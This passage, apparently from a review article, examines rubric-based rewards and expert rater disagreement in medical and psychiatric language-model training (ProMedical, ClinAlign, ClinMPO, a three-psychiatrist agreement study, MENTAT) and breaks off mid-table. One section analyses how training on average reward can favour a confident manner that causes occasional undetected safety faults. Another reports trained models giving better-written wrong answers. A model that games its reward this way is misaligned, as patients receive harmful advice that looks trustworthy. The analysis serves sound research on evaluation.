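The team compares two answers by first counting the safety faults in each, and the answer with fewer faults wins. If the counts are equal, the team compares proficiency, and if that is also equal, excellence. In one of the paper's examples, a couple who had lost an earlier pregnancy asks about a prenatal blood test. The more comforting answer claims "15+ years" of experience in reading such reports. This counts as a safety fault, so the plainer answer wins.

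Reinforcement learning needs a number, so the team combines the three parts into

$$r = \min\big(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 1+\beta\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

where $S_1$ is the proficiency score, $S_2$ the number of bonus criteria the answer meets and $S_3$ the number of safety faults. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of each bonus, and $\beta$ leaves room above 1 so that an answer with perfect proficiency can still gain from them. Because the penalty $\lambda$ is at least as large as the highest possible positive score, a single fault cancels everything an answer can earn. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, $\beta$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 1.2, three answers to the couple might score as follows:

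| Answer | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and warm, but claims to be an experienced doctor | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Mostly complete, plain | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, nearly useless | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under HealthBench's formula, points earned elsewhere could offset the first answer's fault, but here they can't. This comes closer to a real limit on harm than the equal weights in the psychotherapy study do.

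Geng and colleagues describe the penalty as a hard constraint. That is true of each answer, but training maximises the average reward, so the model can still learn behaviour that causes occasional faults if it raises scores enough overall. Suppose a more confident manner adds 0.2 to every answer's score but causes a safety fault in one answer out of ten. With a penalty of 1.2, the average gain is 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.08, so training would favour that manner. It would stop doing so only if faults occurred in more than about 17% of answers. With a penalty of 10, that limit would be 2%. GRPO's rescaling of rewards shifts the exact limit. A developer who wants serious faults to be very rare therefore needs a much larger penalty than the minimum the team requires.

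The penalty also works only if the fault is detected. During training, the reward model does the detecting, and any fault it misses goes unpenalized. In tests, it caught 86.8% of the safety faults.

### One reward model, one criterion at a time

An ordinary reward model returns one number for an answer. ProMedical's also reads a criterion, $c$, and returns a number for that criterion alone. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

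$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1,c)-r_\phi(x,y_2,c)\big)$$

and a pair of answers with 20 applicable criteria becomes 20 training examples. One answer can win on accuracy and lose on safety, and the model learns both facts, whereas a single overall preference would hide one of them. The formula above then combines the separate results.

For a test set, the team built 795 more cases in the same way and had ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, check them. The physicians judged answers independently, without knowing where the answers came from, and a third, senior physician settled disagreements. They spent about 30 minutes on each case, far longer than in ClinAlign, and were paid $4 per case.

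Their weighted kappa was 0.88, compared with about 0.36 for physicians judging individual criteria in HealthBench. Gemini's criteria are longer and more exact, which may make them easier to apply. But the paper describes the physicians' task as verifying answers against the rubric. If they saw GPT-4.1's verdicts first, their agreement would be partly due to starting from the same suggestion.

The cases yielded 5,505 comparisons of two answers on one criterion. These are the shares that different models judged correctly, with the last column giving the final ranking of the two answers:

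| Judge | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model, on Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| ProMedical reward model, on Llama 3 8B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| PairRM, a general preference model | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B without further training | 49.7% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 64.3% |

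The ProMedical model's lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from safety, which accounts for only 230 of the comparisons. The model judged 201 of them correctly, compared with 178 for GPT-5.

The paper's abstract reads as though training improved the overall accuracy of Qwen3 8B's answers by 22.3% and their safety by 21.7%. Those numbers match the differences between the first and last rows of the table. They measure how much better the reward model became at judging answers, not how good the trained model's own answers are.

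PairRM is a poor baseline for judging single-score reward models because it was trained on different data. Geng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the data and removing the criteria. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.2% overall and from 90.3% to 81.3% on safety. The starting values don't match the main results, which give 88.5% as a safety score and 90.3% as a proficiency score, so the authors may have swapped two columns. Either way, the single-score model is between 5 and 9 points worse.

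The advantage was smaller on UltraMedical, an existing medical preference dataset from another team. Geng and colleagues relabelled its pairs with their rubrics, then trained three reward models, showing the first no criteria, the second the whole rubric, and the third one criterion at a time. The scores were 81.9, 82.3 and 83.6 starting from Qwen3, and 81.9, 82.5 and 83.1 starting from Llama 3. Separating the criteria helped by one or two points in both cases.

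Their comparison of finished models is harder to use. A model trained with a single combined reward reportedly scored 81.5 on safety, compared with 90.26 for one trained with separate criteria, while proficiency hardly differed. But the second model's three scores (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) are identical to the paper's figures for the reward model's accuracy as a judge. Two different measurements would almost never match to two decimals on all three attributes, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake. Until the authors correct it, the claim that separate criteria make a model's answers safer rests mainly on the reward model results.

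### When training and test rubrics are alike

ProMedical's high scores may partly reflect practice with one kind of rubric, because Gemini wrote both the training and test criteria from the same instructions. The questions don't overlap, however, and physicians checked the test labels. ProMedical's reward model had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of what counts as a safety fault under these rules, while GPT-5 had to infer it from the wording. Some of the 10-point gap on safety must reflect this familiarity. On UltraMedical, the full method beat training on the dataset's original labels by only 3 points (83.6 against 80.5).

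ClinAlign had a more independent test, since OpenAI's physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics and the training questions came from elsewhere. Its training still resembled the test in less direct ways. The drafting instructions given to GPT-5.1 emphasised many of the qualities that HealthBench measures, and the principles deal with emergencies and missing information, which are both HealthBench themes. The team also chose the training judge because it agreed with HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on 87.6% of verdicts. Lyu and colleagues warn that an earlier project risked fitting the benchmark because it derived its training rubrics from benchmark examples.

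The larger Qwen3 model gained 18.4 points on HealthBench Hard and 44.5 on creative writing, where a model compares or grades free-form answers, but only 4.9 on medical reasoning. This is evidence against narrow practice for HealthBench, because a model that had learned only what HealthBench rewards would not have improved so much at creative writing. Training against one model judge may teach a model what such judges rate highly in general, which would fit these scores. No physician rated the trained ClinAlign models' answers, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain a physician would recognise as better advice.

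### ClinMPO: three clinicians check the result

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) did have clinicians rate the answers of a model trained on criteria. Their method, ClinMPO, trains small models to answer multiple-choice psychiatry questions and explain their choices.

Five psychiatry experts wrote a single rubric for all questions. Its first attribute, clinical accuracy and completeness, has five parts: the causes of the illness, symptoms, examination results, alternative diagnoses and treatment. An answer gets 2 points for each part it handles correctly and 0 otherwise. It also gets either 1 or −1 for clarity and concision, and either 1 or −1 for organization and logical coherence. The reward is the sum of these scores.

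Clinical accuracy has more total influence than the last two attributes because it has five parts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller scores for those two attributes, but GRPO uses only differences between answers, and the difference between passing and failing is 2 points for every item. A wordy explanation therefore lowers an answer's score by as much as a wrong treatment plan.

A reward model based on Qwen3 8B applied the rubric during training. It learned to do so from 18,569 examples that GPT-5 had generated from 4,474 psychiatry articles. Five experts checked a tenth of the examples and found 83.1% of those acceptable. No clinician scored individual answers for the training.

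On a test set of 1,737 difficult questions, ClinMPO raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 28.3% to 32.4%, compared with 30.9% for 300 medical students. Part of that gain may be an artefact of how the team selected the questions. They chose ones that fewer than nine of 13 models had answered correctly, and Qwen3 8B was one of the 13, so its untrained score was likely to be low. ClinMPO scored 1 to 2 points higher than GRPO with a reward only for the right option, a comparison that the selection does not bias in this way.

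For 521 of the questions, three clinicians then scored explanations by the original Qwen3 8B and the ClinMPO version on the three attributes, without knowing which model had written which. The team averaged the clinicians' scores.

| Attribute | ClinMPO better | Same | ClinMPO worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and concision | 63.9% | 33.6% | 2.5% |
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 48.9% | 28.8% | 22.3% |
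| Organization and logical coherence | 44.7% | 53.2% | 2.1% |

The trained model did better on all three attributes, so people with clinical training can see at least some of the improvement from training on criteria. ClinAlign lacks this kind of evidence. But the improvement was broadest in clarity, and clinical accuracy was the only attribute on which many answers got worse, about 116 of the 521.

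The reward model's accuracy may help explain this. When both it and the clinicians had a preference, they chose the same answer in all 152 cases for clarity and 70 of 72 for organization, but only 147 of 205 (71.7%) for clinical accuracy. The training signal was most reliable for the qualities that are easiest to see. The original model's style also left plenty of room for improvement. In a published example, it switches repeatedly between two options and overlooks the correct one. When only some answers in a group ramble like this, the clarity score varies a lot and strongly influences training.

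The clinicians did not see answers from the other trained versions. Before reinforcement learning, the ClinMPO model had gone through SFT on thousands of questions with model explanations, and that alone could have made it more concise. Including the SFT version in the comparison would have shown how much the criteria added. The clinicians also scored the answers on the same attributes that the reward had used. Clinicians asked only which explanation they would trust might have noticed faults that the rubric doesn't list, or cared less about concision.

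Lin and colleagues looked separately at the questions that the original model had answered correctly and the trained model got wrong. On these, the score for clinical accuracy fell by 1.88 points out of 10, but clarity rose by 0.38 and organization by 0.25. Because the wrong answers were better written, a reader without psychiatric training would have found the mistakes harder to notice.

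## Three psychiatrists rating the same 360 responses

The ClinMPO team averaged its three clinicians' scores, a common way to deal with raters who differ. Averaging works well if all the raters apply the same standard and each makes only small errors. Jafari and colleagues tested whether this is true of psychiatrists who judge chatbots' replies about mental health. All the labels came from three certified psychiatrists, who scored the same 360 responses on eight attributes. The researchers measured how closely the scores agreed, then interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why they disagreed so often.

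### Ninety prompts, four models, eight attributes

The team wrote 90 prompts covering ten kinds of harm a bad reply could do, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging an anxious person to avoid what they fear. Each kind has nine prompts, which combine three levels of severity with three levels of directness, meaning how openly the invented user describes their symptoms. The severity levels draw on standard clinical scales. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt once. Newer models have since replaced all four.

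Two of the eight attributes concern safety: how severe the potential harm is, and how likely a user is to act on harmful content. The other six concern quality:

- Correctness: the reply agrees with clinical evidence.
- Relevance: it deals with this user's situation and not with the topic in general.
- Active listening: it reflects what the user wrote and asks about it.
- Empathy and validation: it is warm and free of stigma.
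- Boundaries and ethical disclaimers: it makes clear what a language model can't do and when to seek professional help.
- Actionability and encouragement: it suggests practical next steps and gives hope.

Each attribute has a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of every level. Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then scored all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 8,640 scores. The interviews afterwards lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

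### How far the scores agreed

| Attribute | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
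| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All scores pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

No attribute comes near an ICC of 0.40 or an alpha of 0.667, the lowest values that the usual guidelines accept. The pooled ICC means that about 27% of the variation reflects real differences between the things rated. This slightly overstates how well the psychiatrists agree on individual attributes, because pooling also counts their agreement that harm scores are generally higher than boundaries scores. The plain average of the eight separate ICCs is 0.21.

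The psychiatrists' figures resemble those of HelpSteer2's general raters on coherence and complexity, the attributes those raters agreed on least. Agreement also varies widely by attribute in other expert panels. In *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, experts had a weighted kappa of 0.45 on correctness and 0.14 on communication quality. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, agreement between two experts was 0.80 on how well replies soothe, 0.69 on how well they reframe and 0.40 on how far they endorse.

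Raters can agree and still have a low ICC if the items they rate differ too little. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) gives an example in which seven native speakers of Italian rated texts on a six-point scale. For texts by other native speakers, most of the raters used almost only the top two levels. They agreed substantially, but the ICC was 0.14. A similar lack of variation probably lowers the two ICCs for harm in the psychiatrists' study, where the mean scores run from 3.94 to 4.78 and 5 means no harm. Adding some plainly dangerous replies would raise the ICC for harm even if the ratings of the other replies stayed the same.

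Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on boundaries by more than a narrow range of scores can explain. A used 3, 4 and 5, while C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2.

Jafari and colleagues explain the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries by saying that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. This is true of the psychiatrists' general level of scoring, but it doesn't mean that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. Alpha can be negative even when no rater ranks any response above another. If rater A gives every response a 4, B a 3 and C a 2, no two of them ever agree on a response, but if their scores were shuffled at random, a third of the pairs would match. Observed disagreement is therefore 1.5 times the expected amount, and alpha is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The ICC for boundaries is small but reliably above zero (95% confidence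 interval 0.051 to 0.123), so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly.

Alpha can even be negative when raters agree well. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how far models recognised a user's growing delusions, day by day. Their ICC was 0.82 overall. They agreed most about four models that never got past the first stage, but alpha was below zero for those models because the scores hardly varied.

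### Three outlooks and one disputed disclaimer

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply.

Psychiatrist A, who treats children and adolescents, first considers whether a reply could hurt someone. A generally passed replies that avoided active harm, even if they did little for the user, and gave the highest scores overall. B, an adult psychiatrist, cares most about whether the person will go on to seek help, and fails a safe reply if it is so cold that the user closes the chat and never tries again. C, who treats both age groups, emphasises culture and development, reasoning that a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. C gave the lowest scores overall.

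The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly over whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a high boundaries score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. C reasoned that a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or what other help they can get, so it has to state its limits every time. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

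Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine conflict of values, and the interviews support them, but the rubric made the conflict look larger than it is. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. Level 2 describes a reply with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. A based the rating on the recommendation, and C based it on the missing disclaimer. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would have let them agree on what the reply contains and disagree only on how much each part matters.

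The outlooks explain the harm scores less well, partly because the paper describes the direction of those scales in two ways. In the rubric, 5 means no harm, but in the results, higher scores mean more harm, and the paper concludes from C's high scores that C saw the replies as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. The rubric's direction is far more plausible, because otherwise all three psychiatrists would have found the typical reply highly dangerous, and the overall means, which add harm scores to quality scores, would make no sense.

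If 5 does mean no harm, C saw the least harm despite being the strictest about boundaries and empathy, and B saw the most, although A is the one who puts safety first. This reading removes one of the paper's main pieces of evidence that C's scores followed a single coherent standard. The account of three outlooks could still be right, since someone can think a reply harmless but inadequate.

The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, and the three differed in specialty and experience (A had practised for 4 years, B for 13 and C for 8). A second safety-minded psychiatrist might have scored like A or been much stricter. The study shows only that these three people had different standards and could explain them. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) suggests more than that when it refers to "the three clinical frameworks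 in use today".

### Eight scores, fewer than eight judgements

Multi-attribute feedback is worth collecting only if raters judge the attributes separately. The scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so each largely predicted the other. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk.

The rubric probably caused part of this overlap, because a reply with no harmful content should get a 5 on both scales, and such replies seem to have been common. Testing whether psychiatrists can tell the two apart would require more replies that are dangerous but unlikely to be followed, or likely to be followed but only mildly harmful.

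Empathy and boundaries should have little to do with each other, since a cold reply can state its limits perfectly. How closely the two scores were related depended on who gave them:

| Psychiatrist | Correlation of empathy with boundaries |
|---|---|
| A | 0.397 |
| B | 0.901 |
| C | 0.051 |

B's two scores were almost interchangeable, which suggests that B entered one general impression twice. A kept the two fairly distinct. C's two scores had the lowest correlation, but C gave 92% of the responses the same boundaries score, and a score that varies so little is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that C judged the two attributes independently.

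Overlap between attributes changes their effective weights in a combined score. If a developer gives all eight attributes a weight of one eighth, the two harm scores behave almost like a single attribute with a weight of one quarter. Empathy and boundaries would merge in the same way with B's ratings, but not with A's, so the same weights would produce different priorities depending on who did the rating. Computing these correlations for each rater before choosing weights requires no new ratings.

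### Where the psychiatrists disagreed most

To locate the disagreement, the team calculated how far, on average, the three scores for each response lay from their mean. This mean deviation is 0.67 for scores of 5, 4 and 3, and 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 3.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Disagreement was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions, while the other six categories all fell between 0.461 and 0.495. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, which leaves out psychosis. The difference of 0.004 between hallucinations and suicidal thoughts is too small to be meaningful with 36 responses per category.

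There is moderate evidence that suicide is harder to agree on than the other categories. The team compared it with the category with the least disagreement, replies that punish behaviour typical of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and found a gap of 0.137 (p = 0.022). Ten categories allow 45 such comparisons, and this one has nearly the widest gap, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The individual responses are more convincing, since the six with the most disagreement all concern suicide or self-harm, as do seven of the top ten.

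Even the ADHD figure of 0.461 is about what results when two psychiatrists agree and the third differs by a full point. The disagreement is worse for suicide, but it exists in every topic.

Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the reply. It was highest for GPT-5 on boundaries (0.921, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4). Grok-4's replies divided the psychiatrists most on empathy. A developer who measures agreement on one model's answers can't assume the figure holds for another model.

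### How many psychiatrists an average would need

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test, gives the gain from averaging more raters:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

It follows from the definitions of the two ICCs, and it reproduces the figures that Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three psychiatrists. Solving for the number of raters $k$ needed to reach a target reliability $T$ gives

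$$k = \frac{T\,(1-\text{ICC}_1)}{\text{ICC}_1\,(1-T)}$$

For a target of 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, $T/(1-T)$ is 3. Rounded up, the pooled scores require nine psychiatrists (3 × 0.731/0.269 = 8.2) and the boundaries scores require 32 (3 × 0.913/0.087 = 31.5).

| Psychiatrists averaged | ICC, all scores pooled | ICC, boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
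| 9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

For the other attributes, the number of psychiatrists ranges from eight for active listening to 16 for likelihood of harm. Few projects could afford to have even eight psychiatrists score every answer.

The numbers are rough, since the confidence interval for boundaries alone allows anything from 22 to 56 psychiatrists, and the true uncertainty is larger. Intervals as narrow as the paper's almost certainly come from resampling the 360 responses, which measures how much the result depends on the choice of responses but not how much it depends on the choice of psychiatrists. Another three psychiatrists might have included nobody as strict as C about disclaimers, and the ICC for boundaries would then have been much higher.

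### A reliable average of incompatible standards

If a developer did hire 32 psychiatrists, a reliability of 0.75 would mean that a second group of 32 psychiatrists would produce similar averages. Those averages still might not describe good care, and it's possible that none of the 64 psychiatrists would endorse them.

On the boundaries scale, for example, A gave 163 responses a 4 and C gave them a 2, for an average of 3. The rubric describes level 3 as a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", in a reply that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist gave these responses that rating. If half the profession agreed with A and half with C, adding raters would only make an average of 3 more certain.

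Jafari makes the point more strongly in an interview with Stanford HAI: "It doesn't matter how many experts you have – 3, 10, or 1,000". According to the article, the team also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the annual meeting of the American Psychiatric Association, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The informal poll is weak evidence about the size of the split, but it makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists in the study were an unusual group.

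An average that matches nobody's standard can still lead to replies that everyone accepts, though, because training favours whatever raises the average rather than aiming for a score of 3. If a reply that recommends a therapist also said that it came from an AI, C would rate it higher and A would probably rate it no lower. Training on the averages would therefore add the disclaimer, producing a reply that both psychiatrists could accept.

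Disagreements are serious when pleasing one psychiatrist means displeasing another. B might well find that a reminder in every message makes the chatbot colder and drives away people who have nobody else to talk to. Averaging the ratings then favours one kind of user over another, though nobody decided that it should. Jafari and colleagues make this argument about fairness. They say that strict boundaries may protect people from relying too much on a chatbot, but that they put off those who can't afford a professional, and that loose boundaries carry the opposite risk. We can't tell from their data how many of the disagreements are of this kind, because the psychiatrists scored existing replies and never said which changes would satisfy them.

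### Whether a better rubric would have helped

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have led the psychiatrists to agree. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes calibrating, and longer discussion might have replaced independent judgement with conformity. The interviews showed that they understood the task but disagreed about what a chatbot should do, and there may be no correct answer to that question for discussion to uncover.

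The development of VERA-MH, a safety test for mental health chatbots, suggests that this is too pessimistic. In an early trial described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations on five dimensions. Their ratings matched only 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk, and 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action. The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that calibrated clinicians using the revised rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77.

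In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the raters filled in a 30-item form. Each item had its own definition and was tied to a single criterion. Suicide risk was one of the areas where the three psychiatrists disagreed most, but the topic itself doesn't rule out agreement.

The two VERA-MH results don't isolate the effect of the rubric, because the conversations and the measure of agreement changed too. Whole conversations also give a rater more information than a single reply. A more serious objection is that clinicians may apply a detailed rubric consistently and still think it measures the wrong things. If the form had an item for whether the chatbot says it is an AI, A and C would give the same answer, but whoever wrote the item would have settled their dispute for them. That can be reasonable, as long as the developers publish the rubric and say whose view it follows.

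Some of the disagreement probably came from missing information, as it did in HealthBench. B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply. The paper treats this as a limit that no rubric could remove, though a short description of the user would reduce it.

### Why the rater matters here and hardly at all in HealthBench

In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The three psychiatrists' average boundaries scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which have a variance of 0.82. The published score distributions suggest a total variance between 1.1 and 1.4, so the psychiatrist's identity explains roughly two thirds of the variation in these scores.

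These percentages are the share of variation in ratings that comes from the rater, so they don't measure agreement. An ICC does, because it is the share that comes from the answers, and a high value is good. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that another team found among clinicians using graded scales, and suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may hide some of the structure in physicians' judgements. The 0.43 should instead be compared with the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.27, which is also not far below the kappa of about 0.38 for HealthBench's physicians. Both groups disagreed a great deal, but the physicians' disagreements changed from case to case, while much of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from fixed differences in standards.

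The type of question probably explains most of this. To give a five-point score for boundaries, each rater has to decide what good boundaries are, and that decision shifts all of that rater's scores in the same direction. With a HealthBench criterion, the grader judges only whether a reply does a specific thing. Another physician has already decided that it matters and how many points it is worth, so the grader's own priorities affect the verdict less.

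Specific wording, rather than the yes-or-no format, would make the psychiatrists agree, and it would have much the same effect on a five-point scale. If they had marked boundaries as adequate or inadequate, with 3 as the pass mark, A would have passed all 360 responses and C at most 28, so the rater would matter as much as before. Asked whether each reply states that it comes from an AI, they would almost certainly have given nearly identical answers.

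HealthBench's small figure also reflects only each physician's overall strictness, so someone who is strict on one criterion and lenient on another looks average. C was like this, giving the lowest scores for boundaries and the highest for harm. When each psychiatrist's scores are averaged across all eight attributes, the variance between the three is only 0.08, a tenth of the figure for boundaries. Jafari's team also chose three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, and one unusual rater has far more influence in a panel of three than in a panel of 186.

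Nobody in either study rated the same response twice, so neither study shows how often a clinician would contradict their own earlier verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-examined slides of atypical breast tissue and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If psychiatrists are similar, some of what looks like a clash of outlooks would also appear when a single psychiatrist rated the same response twice.

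### What the disagreement would do to a trained model

Jafari and colleagues infer that a reward model trained on labels like these would learn the raters' peculiarities as much as the quality of the replies, but they did not train a model to test this. How far the inference holds depends on how a developer turns the scores into training data.

The risk is greatest with supervised fine-tuning on answers that score above a fixed threshold. If developers kept every reply with a boundaries score of at least 4, they would keep 232 of the 360 using A's scores and at most 28 using C's. The two models might behave quite differently. The same problem arises when psychiatrists divide the replies between them, because a reply rated by C would score lower than an equally good one rated by A. Subtracting each psychiatrist's own average first would remove much of that error.

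Differences in strictness affect preference pairs less than they affect scores. If psychiatrist A scores two replies 5 and 4, and psychiatrist C scores them 3 and 2, both prefer the first reply, so DPO receives the same pair from each. Strictness explains much of the disagreement on boundaries, and removing its effect would raise the ICC from 0.09 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

Converting the ratings to pairs creates a different problem. C gave all but 28 replies the same score, so two replies picked at random would tie about 85% of the time, and a developer who discards ties would lose most of C's opinion. C's insistence on a disclaimer would then influence training only through pairs that include one of those 28 replies, so C would contribute the fewest preferences about disclaimers despite having the firmest view on them.

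The team recommends that developers measure agreement on each attribute before deciding how to combine scores, and average scores only where agreement is adequate. Where it isn't, raters should state their clinical outlook before they begin, so that developers can keep the ratings for each outlook separate in training. For a product with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, developers could give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits it. Developers of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user is idly curious or in danger, so the team suggests treating strong disagreement between experts as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

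## MENTAT: keeping psychiatrists' disagreement in the labels

When several psychiatrists disagree about which answer is best, a developer can also record the split in the label, for example that two thirds of them preferred answer A. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with such labels, called MENTAT. They designed it for testing models and did not train any on it, but they suggest that others could use its labels in training.

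### Who wrote the questions

Nine doctors who practise psychiatry in the United States produced all the questions and ratings, without help from a language model. Five of them wrote the questions, each with five possible answers, and marked one answer as the best. A colleague then checked each question, and the doctors settled conflicts by debate. The 203 questions cover five areas of daily work:

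- Diagnosis (50 questions): naming the most likely disorder.
- Treatment (47): for example, choosing a drug and its starting dose.
- Monitoring (49): for example, deciding what to measure after a patient starts a drug.
- Triage (28): judging how urgent a situation is and what should happen next.
- Documentation (29): summarising a long report or choosing the billing code for a visit.

The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring each have one correct answer. The doctors deliberately made the triage and documentation questions ambiguous. In one triage question, a patient smiles and waves at their psychiatrist from across the room at the gym, and the psychiatrist has to choose an appropriate response. Other cases involve deciding whether to admit someone to hospital against their will. A billing code depends partly on the length of the visit, which can be measured, but also on its risk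 and complexity, which clinicians judge differently. Two good psychiatrists may also leave different things out of a summary of the same interview.

### From sliders to probabilities

Eight of the doctors rated the answers to the 57 ambiguous questions. For each option they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how valid they thought it was, and they judged each option independently, so several could score high. The team collected 657 annotations, about 11.5 per question. (An annotation is one doctor's ratings of all five options.)

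If eight doctors each rated all 57 questions once, they would produce 456 annotations, so at least 201 of the annotations must be repeат ratings by a doctor of the same question. These repeats could show how often psychiatrists contradict their own earlier ratings, which neither the HealthBench data nor the study by Jafari and colleagues can show. The repeats also give extra weight to whoever rated a question most often.

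Krippendorff's alpha for individual questions ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8. MENTAT kept every question, because dropping those with low agreement might have removed the ambiguity it was meant to capture. HelpSteer2, by contrast, filtered out contested prompts. A badly worded question can also produce a low alpha, so a low alpha alone doesn't show that a question is ambiguous for good clinical reasons.

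The team then turned each annotation into comparisons between pairs of options. If a doctor gave one option 80 and another 60, the first beat the second. They fitted a hierarchical version of the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons, which adds two numbers for each rater $a$:

$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big[-\big(d_a + c_a\,(u_i-u_j)\big)\big]}$$

Here $u_i$ is the strength of option $i$, which is the same for all raters. The slope $c_a$ measures how sharply a rater separates the options. If one option is 0.5 stronger than another and the offset $d_a$ is 0, a rater with a slope of 2 prefers it 73% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 only 56% of the time. The offset is harder to interpret because a positive value gives each of two equally strong options a better than even chance of beating the other. All eight raters had positive offsets, which the team interprets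 as a tendency to single out one favourite. Limits on the slope and offset prevent the model from using extreme values to explain away a dissenting rater.

The last step leaves out the raters' own numbers and converts the strengths into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

One of the experts also identified options that were plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code. The team set their probabilities to 0 and rescaled the rest. With invented strengths, the result looks like this:

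| Option | Strength | Probability | After the expert rules out D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| E | −2.0 | 0.02 | 0 |

As a check, the team compared how the two models ranked the question writer's choice. The hierarchical model always placed it in the top three options, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes placed it last.

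Each final probability is a single best estimate of how opinion divides, with no confidence interval. Lamparth and colleagues did calculate confidence intervals for the average slider scores, by resampling the annotations. With about a dozen annotations from eight people, a lead of 0.55 to 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

The conversion also hides whether the doctors agreed. Options A and B come out equally strong if all eight doctors give both a 90, but also if four doctors give A 90 and B 10 and the other four do the reverse. In the first case, a model can safely recommend either option. In the second case, half the doctors would object to whichever option it recommends.

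### How the models did

Lamparth and colleagues tested 22 models, none of them current, on 183 of the questions, and excluded one model that might have been guessing. These are some of the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 20%.

| Model | All | Diagnosis | Treatment | Monitoring | Triage | Documentation |
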